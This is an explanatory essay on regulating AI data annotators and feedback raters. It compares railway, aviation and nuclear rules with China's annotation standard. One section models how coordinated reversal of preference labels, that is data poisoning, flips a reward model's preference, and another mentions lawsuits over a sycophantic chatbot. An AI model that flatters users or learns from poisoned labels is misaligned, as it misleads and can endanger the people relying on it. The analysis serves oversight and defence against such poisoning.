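# Should data annotators and feedback raters be regulated as safety-critical personnel?

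## How people's labels and ratings shape an AI model

Data annotators and feedback raters supply the human judgements that companies use to train AI models. An annotator labels data or writes example answers for a model to learn from, and a rater scores or compares a model's answers. Where the difference does not matter, "rater" covers both. Most are contractors, and most find the work through a labelling vendor, a company or platform that recruits and manages raters for the developer. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how to use the labels.

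In several industries, the law places requirements on workers whose individual failures could seriously harm other people, such as train controllers, aircraft mechanics and nuclear plant staff. Whether raters resemble these workers depends heavily on how much one person's judgement affects the finished model.

*Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, divides the training of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, into three stages. In self-supervised learning, the model learns the patterns of language from an enormous body of unlabelled text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on examples that people have labelled or written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes next, raters judge the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they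 preferred. Developers repeat the later stages to correct faults as they find them, and they now also use models to produce many of the ratings.

### One item's route to the training run

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents to describe an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI first runs each conversation through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, but acknowledges that some sensitive details get past it. A contractor then opens a dashboard, chooses a task and reads the user's prompt. The contractor doesn't see the username, but sometimes sees a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which outlines what that person has used the chatbot for and occasionally where they live.

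The contractor then summarizes what the user seems to want, and finally rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT answers. According to an instruction guide, a good answer grasps the user's intent, helps accurately, and is clear and "appropriately warm". Contractors must escalate anything with "potential safety concerns". Other documents Cox obtained cover sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as human-like. OpenAI decides the policy on these matters, but the policy reaches the model through a very large number of small decisions by people who did not write it.

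Their work then goes to a reviewer, who is often another contractor. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes this review on OpenAI projects that can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Reviewers check, among other things, whether raters had a chatbot do the work. Signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast completion. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI-detection software or tell raters what made them suspicious. The vendor holds the contract and can end it. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. Such checks probably work better on written critiques, where pasted text leaves traces, than on bare choices between two answers, where a careless click looks the same as a considered one.

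In the standard method, developers train a model on preference labels. Each label contains a prompt and two answers, and records which answer a rater judged better. The basic training formula does not include the rater's identity, the time taken or the reviewer's notes, but a developer can keep these records and use them to discard or reweight labels.

### Four kinds of work

These workers do more than compare answers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for the platform Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them worked on language models, for instance by writing prompts or evaluating answers to other people's prompts. The jobs fall into four kinds, and mistakes in each kind reach the model in a different way.

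Labelling data is the oldest way people shape an AI model. An annotator marks figures in a street scene as pedestrians or cyclists, or flags a piece of text as violent. These labels often train a separate filter or classifier, so a labelling error changes what that filter catches before it changes anything the main model writes.

Annotators who write example answers affect the model more directly, because in supervised fine-tuning it learns to reproduce each example, including its tone, omissions and factual mistakes. The data contains no competing answer to the same prompt to offset the example's influence, although other examples may do so.

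RLHF depends on people comparing a model's responses. In a Guardian investigation reprinted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, a worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied Google with raters, described receiving a prompt, either from a user or synthetic, along with two sample responses. The rater's output can be as small as a single choice.

The fourth job, writing scoring guides and test tasks, has grown quickly. A scoring guide, or rubric, is a checklist that another person or a model uses to mark answers. Test tasks need realistic material. OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI asked contractors for actual documents, spreadsheets and code from their jobs, each paired with the original request, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature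 on Chinese AI data companies, describes the same shift in China, with demand moving from labels to tasks, simulated work environments and verifiers, programs that check whether a model has completed a task.

A mistake in this last kind of work can do more damage than one wrong preference label, which is a single data point, because a wrong scoring guide misgrades every answer marked against it. Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can miss such faults. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that human engineers had screened, and 虎嗅网 reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks in a later check had substantial problems. SWE-bench Verified is used to measure models, not train them, and the 138 tasks may not represent the whole set. But a training task with the same defect would reward the wrong behaviour each time the model attempted it.

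Any of the four can be safety annotation, which is labelling meant to teach a model to respond safely rather than to teach it a task. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Rating an answer for excessive flattery concerns style, but it may also affect safety. Cox notes lawsuits alleging that an over-sycophantic ChatGPT model contributed to several suicides. If a rule applied only to "safety" raters, regulators would have to decide whether it covered the people on Project Lily.

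### From preference labels to scores

RLHF usually turns preference labels into training pressure by way of a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The aim is for higher numbers to go to answers that raters would prefer. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, set out the standard mathematics, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

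$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the scores matters: adding five to both changes nothing. A gap of zero means raters split evenly, and a large positive gap means nearly all of them choose A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the dataset.

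If 100 raters compare the same two answers and 70 prefer A, the log-probability of their labels is $70 \ln \sigma(d) + 30 \ln (1 - \sigma(d))$, where $d$ is the gap $r_A - r_B$. This peaks where $\sigma(d) = 0.70$, so $d = \ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85.

Suppose some of the 70 labels for A are reversed, by mistake or through data poisoning (deliberately corrupting training data to change how a model behaves).

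| Labels for A reversed | Recorded split, A to B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 to 30 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 60 to 40 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 50 to 50 | 0 |
| 21 | 49 to 51 | −0.04 |

Ten reversals cut the gap by about half, and the twenty-first puts B ahead.

All of those reversals point the same way, which matters more than how many there are. Xu and colleagues give the formula for errors that can affect any label. If each label has probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped and the true share preferring A is $p$, the expected recorded share is $(1 - \varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1 - p)$. With $p = 0.70$ and $\varepsilon = 0.21$, the recorded share is 0.616 and the gap is still about 0.47. Scattered errors shrink the gap but cannot reverse its sign until more than half of all labels are wrong. Twenty-one raters who share a bias or a plan therefore do much more damage than twenty-one distracted raters.

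Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The exact solution that Xu and colleagues quote for this trade-off implies that training multiplies the model's odds of giving A instead of B by $e^{d/\beta}$. If, for illustration, $\beta = 0.1$ and the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, the honest labels make the odds about 4,800 to 1 in favour of A. With ten labels reversed, the odds are about 58 to 1, so A still appears 98% of the time in a choice between the two. With 21 reversed, A appears only 40% of the time. Shrinking the majority for A therefore has little effect on the output compared with reversing it. Real training stops short of the exact solution, so the figures are only a guide to this pattern.

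Some developers and researchers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which merges two steps into one by applying the same Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself. Reversed labels also affect models trained this way.

The example leaves out a good deal, most importantly that a reward model generalises across prompts. The same network parameters produce the scores for every answer to every prompt, including prompts no rater ever saw, so the 100 labels on A and B do not alone determine the scores of those two answers. Reversing 21 of those labels might barely change the scores if thousands of labels on similar pairs push in the opposite direction. But a mild, consistent habit across many pairs, such as favouring the more flattering answer, can raise the scores of flattering answers even on subjects the raters never covered. The 21% in the example is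 therefore not a threshold for a real system. The true figure could be higher or much lower, and only experiments can determine it.

The example also leaves out some smaller complications. Developers would rarely pay 100 people to judge one pair. If only one person judges it, that person decides the label, so redundant labelling (giving the same item to several raters and combining their answers) offers some protection. Errors cluster in certain kinds of comparison, and Xu and colleagues let the chance of a flipped label vary with how long the answers are, how difficult the text is and how close the two scores are. The formula places all raters on a single scale, so it counts the 30 who chose B as noise even if they just hold different values.

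### The vendor market in 2026

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, is among the largest vendors. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced a $20 billion valuation in November and said the company's network had more than five million experts. But Mercor pays only 30,000 contractors a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Anyone drafting a rule for "raters" would have to say which group it covers, since the network is more than 150 times the size of the group paid each day.

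Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from a few companies that build foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on a company financial document. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Mercor's rivals include Scale AI, Surge AI, Turing and Handshake AI. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) put Surge's 2025 valuation at $25 billion, and 虎嗅网 puts Scale's at over $29 billion when Meta invested that year. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also names Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen. China has younger equivalents, such as UniPat, which was reportedly in talks in September at a $2.5 billion valuation. The two markets may soon overlap, as The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion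 as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking Chinese developers as clients.

Developers find raters in several ways. On an open marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a developer posts a task and a price, and workers pick it up. Mercor works more like a staffing agency. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes it placing tens of thousands of experts on part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google's use of GlobalLogic is closer to conventional outsourcing. Scale AI has run its own worker platforms, called Outlier (as Nieman Lab reports) and Remotasks. Developers can also recruit raters themselves, but the large projects described above used intermediaries.

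A vendor can fail in ways that neither the rater nor the developer controls. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in the spring of 2026, and Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, attributes the loss of Meta's business to that breach. If a scheme had vendors collect more personal information about raters, a breach could expose more of it.

Raters often know little about where their work goes. Privacy International, drawing on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, describes Kenyan workers on Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned the platform. Projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst", and some workers could not tell what their labels were for. This secrecy is common but not universal. The contractors in Cox's reporting knew they were working on OpenAI's models, and their Project Lily guide described fairly plainly what a good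 answer looked like. Even a well-briefed rater may have no way to learn whether a particular rating was used for training, used in a test or discarded.

The people who commission data work may also know little about the workers who do it. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people who had commissioned AI data work on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Many held untested assumptions about who the workers were and chose them using improvised qualification tasks. The interviews ended in January 2023, before the rise of the expert vendors, so they may make current practice at the big developers look better or worse than it is. The study's account of how the work is structured has held up better. A worker who notices something wrong with a dataset often has to raise it through a third-party platform, with a client who holds most of the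 power.

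## What the law asks of safety-critical workers in other industries

Railways, aircraft maintenance and nuclear power also depend on contractors and agency staff, so safety law in each industry has had to specify who is responsible for workers whom one company hires and another directs. British railway law defines certain tasks as "safety critical" and attaches duties to them. European aviation law focuses mainly on the person who signs off a repair, and US nuclear law on who may enter a plant unescorted. All three place obligations on both companies and workers, but the railway rules place almost all of them on companies.

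### British railways: tasks and the companies that control them

*The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, usually called ROGS, define safety-critical work as any listed task that could significantly affect the health or safety of people on the transport system. The list includes driving and dispatching trains, signalling, operating level crossings, coupling vehicles, controlling the electricity supply, maintaining track and vehicles, and protecting people who work near the line. The regulations also cover volunteers who do this work.

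The Office of Rail Regulation's *Safety Critical Tasks* (2007) explains why each task is on the list. For example, control-centre staff who direct others after an equipment failure do safety-critical work because their instructions can directly affect how trains move. The 1994 regulations that ROGS replaced used broad job titles, according to the *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* (2021), by the Department for Transport and the Office of Rail and Road, as the regulator is now called. "Rater" is a similarly broad job title. A rule modelled on ROGS would cover particular labelling tasks rather than a vendor's whole workforce.

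ROGS also exempt maintenance from the safety-critical category if a safety-critical worker, or a company in control of the work, supervises and checks it, and the checker has passed an assessment in that task. Driving has no such exemption, presumably because nobody can correct a missed signal before the train passes it.

Whether a task is safety-critical also depends on where it is done. The Office of Rail Regulation's *ROGS*, a guide to the terms in the regulations, classes fitting a bogie (the wheeled frame under a carriage) back on a train in service as a safety-critical task, but not reconditioning one in a distant workshop. General health and safety law still covers the workshop. Similarly, under the guide, someone who supervises a trainee on the live railway is a safety-critical worker, but someone who teaches in a simulator is not. Labelling looks more like the workshop than the live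 railway, since a rater produces a component that somebody else later builds into a model. But a developer may find it much harder to see a fault in a batch of preference labels than a fitter would in a bogie, which can be inspected and measured.

The main duties fall on the "controller of safety critical work", meaning any organisation that manages, supervises or controls the work as part of its business, whether or not it employs the worker. In the regulator's example, an agency supplies a worker to a specialist subcontractor, the lowest in a chain of three contractors working for the company that runs the track. All three contractors and the track company are controllers, with duties that depend on their roles. The agency is not a controller, although the regulator expects it to make basic competence checks when it signs someone up. If the worker is self-employed, whichever organisation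 controls the work is responsible.

By the same logic, a labelling vendor that only found workers for a developer would not have the main duty, but one that also assigned tasks and reviewed the results would probably share it with the developer.

A controller must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that people do the work only if an impartial assessor has found them competent and physically and mentally fit. It must keep a written record of each assessment, show it to other controllers on reasonable request, and continue to monitor the worker. The regulator also wants the assessors to face assessment of similar rigour. Part 4 of ROGS, which covers safety-critical work, does not require a criminal-record check or any other inquiry into trustworthiness, and the 2006 reform dropped an older requirement for these workers to carry formal identification. Railway law therefore shows that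 safety-critical status can require qualification without vetting.

Controllers must also make arrangements to stop people working when they are tired enough to endanger themselves or others. Before 2006, fatigue rules generally set maximum hours. *Rail staff fatigue* (Mawhood, 2017) describes the rules that replaced them as "goal-setting", meaning that companies may choose their own arrangements provided these control the risk. Following ORR's guidance, *Managing rail staff fatigue*, will normally be enough to comply with the law.

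If a controller has reason to doubt someone's competence or fitness, it must review the assessment without unreasonable delay, reassess the person if necessary, and keep the railway safe in the meantime. The worker's only explicit duty in Part 4 is to cooperate, though general health and safety law requires employees to take reasonable care. After serious accidents, the authorities tend to focus on the company. The *Recommendation Status Report* (2026) records that, after a train hit the buffers at London Bridge in December 2024, investigators recommended that the operator, Govia Thameslink Railway, set a timetable for improving its fatigue management. ORR's prosecutions in 2024–25 included two of Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, over trackworkers' deaths at Margam and Surbiton.

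Safety-critical status gives workers limited benefits. The fatigue duty protects their own health as well as other people's, but Part 4 contains no provisions on pay and no right to appeal against a failed assessment.

### Aircraft maintenance: the release signature

European aviation law places particular weight on who signs off maintenance work. *Consolidated Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014 on Continuing Airworthiness* (2020), compiled by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, contains the rules for engineers' licences (Part-66) and maintenance organisations (Part-145). The legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines "certifying staff" as the personnel responsible for releasing an aircraft or component after maintenance. Other people may have done the work, and many of them need no licence, but the organisation must still check that they are competent.

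Britain has kept the European wording in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*. Before an aircraft flies again, authorised certifying staff must issue a certificate of release to service. They may do so only after someone has verified that the organisation has properly completed all the maintenance ordered, and only if no known non-compliance endangers flight safety. The aircraft's operator must be told of any new defects or unfinished work they find. Certifying staff sign "on behalf of the organisation", so the signature identifies a responsible person without relieving the company of responsibility.

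A person needs two permissions to sign off aircraft maintenance. The first is a Part-66 licence, which the authority issues to people who have passed examinations and gained enough practical experience. The second is an individual authorisation from the maintenance organisation, which must ensure that the licence holder has at least six months of relevant experience in any two-year period and receives recurrent training. Organisations can subcontract work only under their own quality system. Separate airport-security rules require background checks.

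In heavy maintenance, the person who releases the aircraft may have seen little of the work. Licensed support staff first confirm that workers have done each group of tasks properly. A more senior engineer then releases the whole aircraft, relying largely on the support staff's records. An investigator can tell from the certificate who accepted the work, but someone else may have left the bolt loose. Even specialists have trouble with the boundaries between these roles. The International Federation of Airworthiness' *EASA Policy on the roles and responsibilities of personnel involved in aircraft* notes that these provisions have frequently raised questions, and that industry sent more after EASA tried to settle some of them in 2015.

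The authority can suspend or revoke the licence of certifying staff who fail in their duties, for example by certifying work they knew nobody had done. But under a separate EU law, Regulation 376/2014, an employer generally may not penalise staff on the basis of a safety report, except for wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. The purpose is to get people to admit honest mistakes while there is still time to fix them.

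This model could work for AI without a licence for every rater, because a qualified person at the developer or vendor would certify a dataset before training began. An aircraft engineer can check a repair against the maintenance manual, but it is less clear what the person certifying a dataset would check, since many preference labels have no agreed right answer.

### US nuclear plants: access and trustworthiness

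US nuclear law goes furthest into workers' private lives, through two overlapping sets of federal rules. The fitness-for-duty rules (10 CFR Part 26) deal mainly with drugs, alcohol and fatigue. The access authorisation rules (10 CFR 73.56) deal with whether a person is trustworthy enough to enter a plant's protected areas without an escort.

At US nuclear reactors, the rules workers must follow depend on their access and their job. According to *FFD program applicability to categories of individuals* in the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of US federal regulations, everyone with unescorted access to a reactor's protected area must join a fitness-for-duty programme. People who operate or maintain equipment that matters to public safety, guard the site, or fill certain fire and emergency roles must also follow work-hour rules. An office worker with unescorted access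 therefore takes the same drug tests as a reactor operator but isn't covered by the work-hour rules.

Contractors are not exempt. The company licensed to operate the plant is responsible for compliance, and the eCFR's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2008) lets it rely on a contractor's own programme only if that programme meets the federal standard.

Workers are tested before they get access, at random, on suspicion, after certain accidents, and as follow-up if they have a history of substance abuse. They may not drink alcohol in the five hours before a scheduled shift. They must also score at least 80% on an examination covering the fitness-for-duty policy and how to spot impairment in colleagues. Separate rules cover whether they can do their jobs.

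Access authorisation adds vetting under section 73.56, which requires the licensee to verify a person's identity and employment history, look into their credit, criminal record and reputation, and arrange a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues then watch for worrying changes in behaviour, and workers must report their own arrests. These checks are partly meant to prevent sabotage, since a competence examination would not reveal that a worker intended it. The staff who run the drug-testing programme face similar checks, because a corrupt tester could let anyone through. The licensee must repeat the credit, criminal and psychological parts of their checks about every five years.

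After a human error that contributes to a serious injury, an excessive release of radiation or a substantial loss of plant safety, the licensee must test the people who made the error but need not test others who were only affected by the event. A first failed drug test normally suspends a worker's access for at least 14 days, and a second suspends it for five years. A worker who tries to cheat the test loses access permanently.

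Workers get more formal protection here than on the railways. Those with critical duties may not normally work more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period or more than 72 hours in any seven days. Testing procedures must protect privacy and due process, and a worker who loses access can learn why and ask for an impartial review. If the plant unexpectedly calls in a worker who has been drinking, it must assess whether that person is fit to work, but it may not punish them for the drinking.

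These requirements may soon loosen. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed a "performance-based framework" for security and fitness for duty. The law firm Pillsbury explains that random testing now generally covers 50% of workers a year. The proposal would cut this to 25% for many plant employees but keep 50% for contractors, vendors and employees in critical roles, because the employees who would be tested less have failed or cheated on fewer tests. The proposal was probably still pending in late October, when gHale (2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order behind both.

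### Vetting, accountability and protection are separable

All three regimes require some kind of qualification. The other elements of safety-critical status are vetting, accountability and protection, which legislators have combined in quite different ways.

| Regime | Vetting | Accountability | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | None under ROGS Part 4 | Mostly on companies that control the work | Duty to manage fatigue |
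| European aircraft maintenance | Through separate airport-security rules | On the person who signs and the organisation behind the signature | Limits on punishment for honest mistakes |
| US nuclear plants | Identity, employment, credit, criminal and psychological checks | On the licensee, with loss of access for individuals | Work-hour limits, privacy rules and review of decisions |

A proposal to treat raters as safety-critical personnel therefore needs to specify which of these it means. A developer could vet raters heavily without giving them any protections, or protect them without running background checks. Raters are currently held accountable in some ways but have little protection. On the OpenAI projects that Cox described, a rater can lose the work over suspected AI use, and reviewers may not explain why they were suspicious. A nuclear worker who lost access that way would have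 a right to know the grounds.

### Whether the rules reduced accidents

There is little evidence that these rules prevent accidents. When ROGS came in, officials expected that extending safety-critical status to more tasks and workers would improve safety, but they could not quantify the benefit. They estimated that the regulations as a whole would cost businesses between £5.0 million and £9.4 million a year. In the 2021 review, 74% of survey respondents agreed that ROGS provided an effective framework for railway safety. But the survey received only 32 replies, none from a trade union or passenger group, in an industry where about 350 organisations have duties under ROGS. ORR's *Impact of ROGS* reports that a third review, in 2025, also found the regulations working well. Approval from regulated companies is some evidence that the rules are workable, but little evidence of how many accidents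 they prevented.

Accident figures don't settle the matter either. SHP's *Exhausting the issue for rail employees* gives an estimate from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch that fatigue was a factor in 111 rail accidents and incidents between March 2000 and November 2010. Because the 2006 reform falls in the middle of that period, a single total cannot show whether things improved afterwards. The article also reports that the special status apparently led some companies to think fatigue mattered only for staff within the ROGS definition, when many others also faced significant risk. A special category of "safety raters" might similarly lead developers to neglect everybody else's work.

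Changing how people work brought one of the clearer safety improvements on the railways. Network Rail has largely stopped relying on lookouts to warn trackworkers of approaching trains, and it now does more maintenance on lines closed to traffic. The investigation branch's *Annual Report for 2025* describes track work as statistically safer as a result, although near misses continue. Better vetting of lookouts might have helped a little, but closing lines during maintenance removed most of the need for lookouts who never make mistakes.

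The NRC bases its case for less drug testing at nuclear plants on how often people fail or evade the tests. Those rates help decide whom to test, but they do not measure accidents. In aviation, the effect of licensing is even harder to assess, because licensing developed alongside better aircraft, better reporting and closer oversight of maintenance companies.

### What seems to justify the status

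The coverage of the three regimes suggests a general test for deciding which workers to single out, although none of them contains one. Special status seems easiest to justify when one person's failure can cause grave harm, later checks may miss the failure, and an investigator can trace it to that person. This test is an inference from the rules and has no legal force, and each regime departs from it somewhere.

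The possibility of grave harm has the firmest basis in the texts. ROGS include it in their definition, but set the fairly low threshold of a "significant" effect on health or safety. A separate NRC proposal from May 2026, for very small reactors, makes the link more explicit. As Pillsbury describes it, an operator could design its own fitness-for-duty programme if it showed either that no credible operator or maintenance error could expose anyone to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) of radiation, or that the reactor would stay within that dose after an accident without anyone having to act. The ordinary nuclear rules fit less well because they cover office workers whose mistakes could not hurt anyone. The danger there is that someone with access might cause harm on purpose.

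Later checks most clearly affect who counts as safety-critical in the railway exemption for supervised maintenance and in aviation, where the person who signs is the last check before flight. But a good backup does not always remove that status. Train drivers remain safety-critical workers even though, as Mawhood notes, vigilance devices can stop a train if the driver becomes inattentive.

Traceability is the weakest of the three. It is central to the aviation signature and to the nuclear rules' requirement of a test for whoever made an error. ROGS barely use it. Their written records show whether a person was competent but not what that person did on a given day, and a controller's duties apply whether or not anyone can identify who caused an accident.

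For raters, the result of the test depends on the kind of work. One mistaken preference label among thousands is unlikely to cause grave harm, and redundant labelling may well catch it. A faulty scoring guide can do wider damage and get past reviewers. A developer can easily record who produced a label or a guide, but tracing a finished model's harmful answer to a particular label is much harder, because training combines that label with many others.

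## The case for training, examining and vetting raters

No regulator or researcher appears to have proposed giving raters the full legal status of safety-critical personnel. China comes closest, with a national standard that says companies should let people label data for generative AI only after they pass an examination. The standard does not require background checks.

The argument for placing duties on individual raters starts with how many people a model reaches. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had 382 million monthly users in May 2026, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026), and users of Chinese AI apps use them about 93 times a month on average. If Doubao's users are typical, a one-in-a-million fault would appear about 35,000 times a month. Because a model can repeat a learned fault wherever a similar prompt comes up,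 the fault can affect more people than a railway signaller's mistake, which endangers the trains on one stretch of line.

Bad labels are also hard to trace after training, and the developer usually has to train the model further because deleting a label does not remove its effect on the model. Bad labels are much easier to catch before training, and the rater has the first chance to get each label right.

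Some raters also see material they could misuse, such as answers from unreleased models. The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily read real users' conversations. A hostile rater could also reverse labels, although this leaves open how many such raters it would take to change a model.

These risks need different remedies, as they do at nuclear plants, because an examination won't expose a saboteur and a background check won't reveal that someone misread the instructions.

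### China's examination for raters

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45674-2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会, 2025), is a specification for safe data annotation issued by the country's market regulator and its standards agency. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers both example answers and preference labels. According to its introduction, annotation "directly determines" the quality and safety of training data and of what a model generates, but the standard offers no evidence for this strong claim. The drafters included the national computer emergency response centre, a police research institute and developers such as Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, which are themselves expected to follow the standard.

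Most of the requirements fall on the "organiser", the person or body that runs the labelling and is directly responsible for its quality. This could be a labelling vendor, or a developer that manages its own raters. Either the organiser or the client that commissioned the data must train the raters in the labelling rules, the software, how to check labels, data security and typical safety risks, with examples of past problems.

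Raters then take an examination on relevant law, understanding of the labelling rules, use of the software, ability to recognise safety risks, and data security. Only those who pass may start work. The organiser must keep records of the process, retrain and re-examine raters at regular intervals and whenever the rules change substantially, and suspend or withdraw permission to work from anyone who fails.

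The standard lets the organiser decide how hard the examination is, so a vendor short of raters could set an easy one. It sets no pass mark, no minimum length of training and no interval between examinations, and it does not require an independent examiner. By comparison, US nuclear workers must score at least 80% on their fitness-for-duty examination, and British railway companies must use an impartial assessor. The organiser also grants the permission to work, so that permission is more like a maintenance company's authorisation of an engineer than the licence the engineer gets from the aviation authority.

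The standard divides the work into four roles. An executor produces the labels and a reviewer checks them. If several executors disagree, an arbitrator decides. A supervisor samples the work of people in every role and deals with security problems, such as data leaking during transfer. All four count as annotators, so the training and examination rules apply to reviewers as well as executors. Within a single task, the executor and the reviewer must be different people.

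Organisers must also use a labelling platform that logs users' actions in enough detail to trace how the data was handled. When someone corrects a label, the organiser must record who wrote the original, who changed it, both versions and when each was written. Raters differed most from aircraft mechanics in traceability, and these logs fill part of that gap. An investigator who suspected a particular label could find out who wrote and approved it, but tracing a model's harmful answer back to that label would be as hard as before.

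A rater who leaves, or who loses permission to work because of a safety problem, must lose access to the platform and the data. That is the most serious consequence for an individual in the standard, which creates no fines or personal liability.

The standard's section on personnel has no rules on criminal records, past employment or identity, no limits on working hours, and no protection for people who read disturbing material. A summary by Tech Jack Solutions lists "personnel background and qualification requirements" among the standard's contents, but the standard contains only the qualification requirements. China requires qualification but not vetting, as British railway law does, though it leaves out that law's duty to manage fatigue.

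### A batch of 10,000 items

The standard separates safety annotation from functional annotation, which teaches a model to perform a task. In one of its safety examples, a user asks for help downloading pirated software. The preferred answer declines, mentions copyright law and suggests legal alternatives, while the rejected answer gives download addresses.

GB/T 45674 recommends that safety annotations make up at least 3% of a dataset, which is 300 items in a batch of 10,000. At least one reviewer must approve each safety annotation. If more than 5% of them then fail verification, which here means at least 16 of the 300, the organiser must discard the batch. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the other 9,700 items must also be discarded.

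This protects the model less if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the executor. Suppose executors get 30 of the 300 wrong. A reviewer who independently catches 80% of the errors leaves six, well under the limit. But if both have misunderstood the same rule, the reviewer may approve all 30.

A full verification would catch those 30 and void the batch, but the standard allows checkers to use a random sample. Checkers who examined 100 of the 300 would expect to find about ten errors. Read literally, the rule compares the number of failures with 5% of all the safety annotations rather than 5% of the sample, so ten failures would not void the batch. A sensible organiser would apply the 5% to the sample and reject the batch, but the standard should probably have specified this.

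For functional annotation, checkers must sample every batch by hand. They send inaccurate items back for relabelling, but if they find any illegal or harmful content, the organiser must discard the whole batch. In this respect the rule is stricter than the one for safety annotation, under which 15 failed annotations would not be enough to discard a batch. But the standard gives no sample size, so checkers may miss the harmful content. If ten of the 9,700 functional items contained harmful content, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time.

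The 3% figure also matters less than it seems. The standard separately recommends at least 200 safety annotations for each of the 31 types of risk on an official list, or 6,200 in total. A dataset would need about 207,000 items for 3% of it to reach that total, so for anything smaller, the recommendation of 200 per risk is stricter. A dataset can't fail an assessment for falling short of either number, because assessors must look at the share of safety annotations but the results needed to pass include no minimum.

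### What changed after the draft

The 2024 draft set a far higher share for safety annotation, at least 30% of the annotation used for fine-tuning, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The final text recommends 3% of all annotation, not just the annotation used for fine-tuning. If all 10,000 items in the example were for fine-tuning, the two versions would compare as follows.

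| | 2024 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended safety annotations | 3,000 | 300 |
| Reviewer approvals needed | At least 3,000 | At least 300 |
| Failures allowed before the batch is void | 150 | 15 |

If only 6,000 of the items were for fine-tuning, the draft's figure would fall to 1,800 and the final text's would stay at 300.

A smaller share does not necessarily make a model less safe, since 300 well-chosen examples could do more good than 3,000 repetitive ones. Other changes affect raters more directly. The draft barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same task, but the final text separates only the executor from the reviewer, so a reviewer could also supervise the task. The draft also limited raters to the data for their own assignments, and the final version omits that rule.

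Perhaps the most significant change is that the final version has assessors check raters through documents and platform records. Under the draft, assessors would have picked raters at random, questioned them about the rules and looked at their work. Under the final version, an assessor can confirm that a vendor's examination covered the right subjects and that every rater passed, without learning whether any of them can apply the rules.

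"Safety" also has a wider meaning in these documents than in most discussions of AI risk. CSET notes that the draft's definition includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly. The final standard refers to a companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026), for its list of risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power and harming the national image, and also includes discrimination, breaches of privacy, intellectual property violations and serious scientific errors.

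Raters must therefore learn to recognise politically forbidden content to qualify. Another country could adopt the examination, the separate reviewers and the logs without the list. It would still have to decide who writes the examination, and on contested subjects that person would in effect decide which opinions raters may express through their labels.

### Legal force and enforcement

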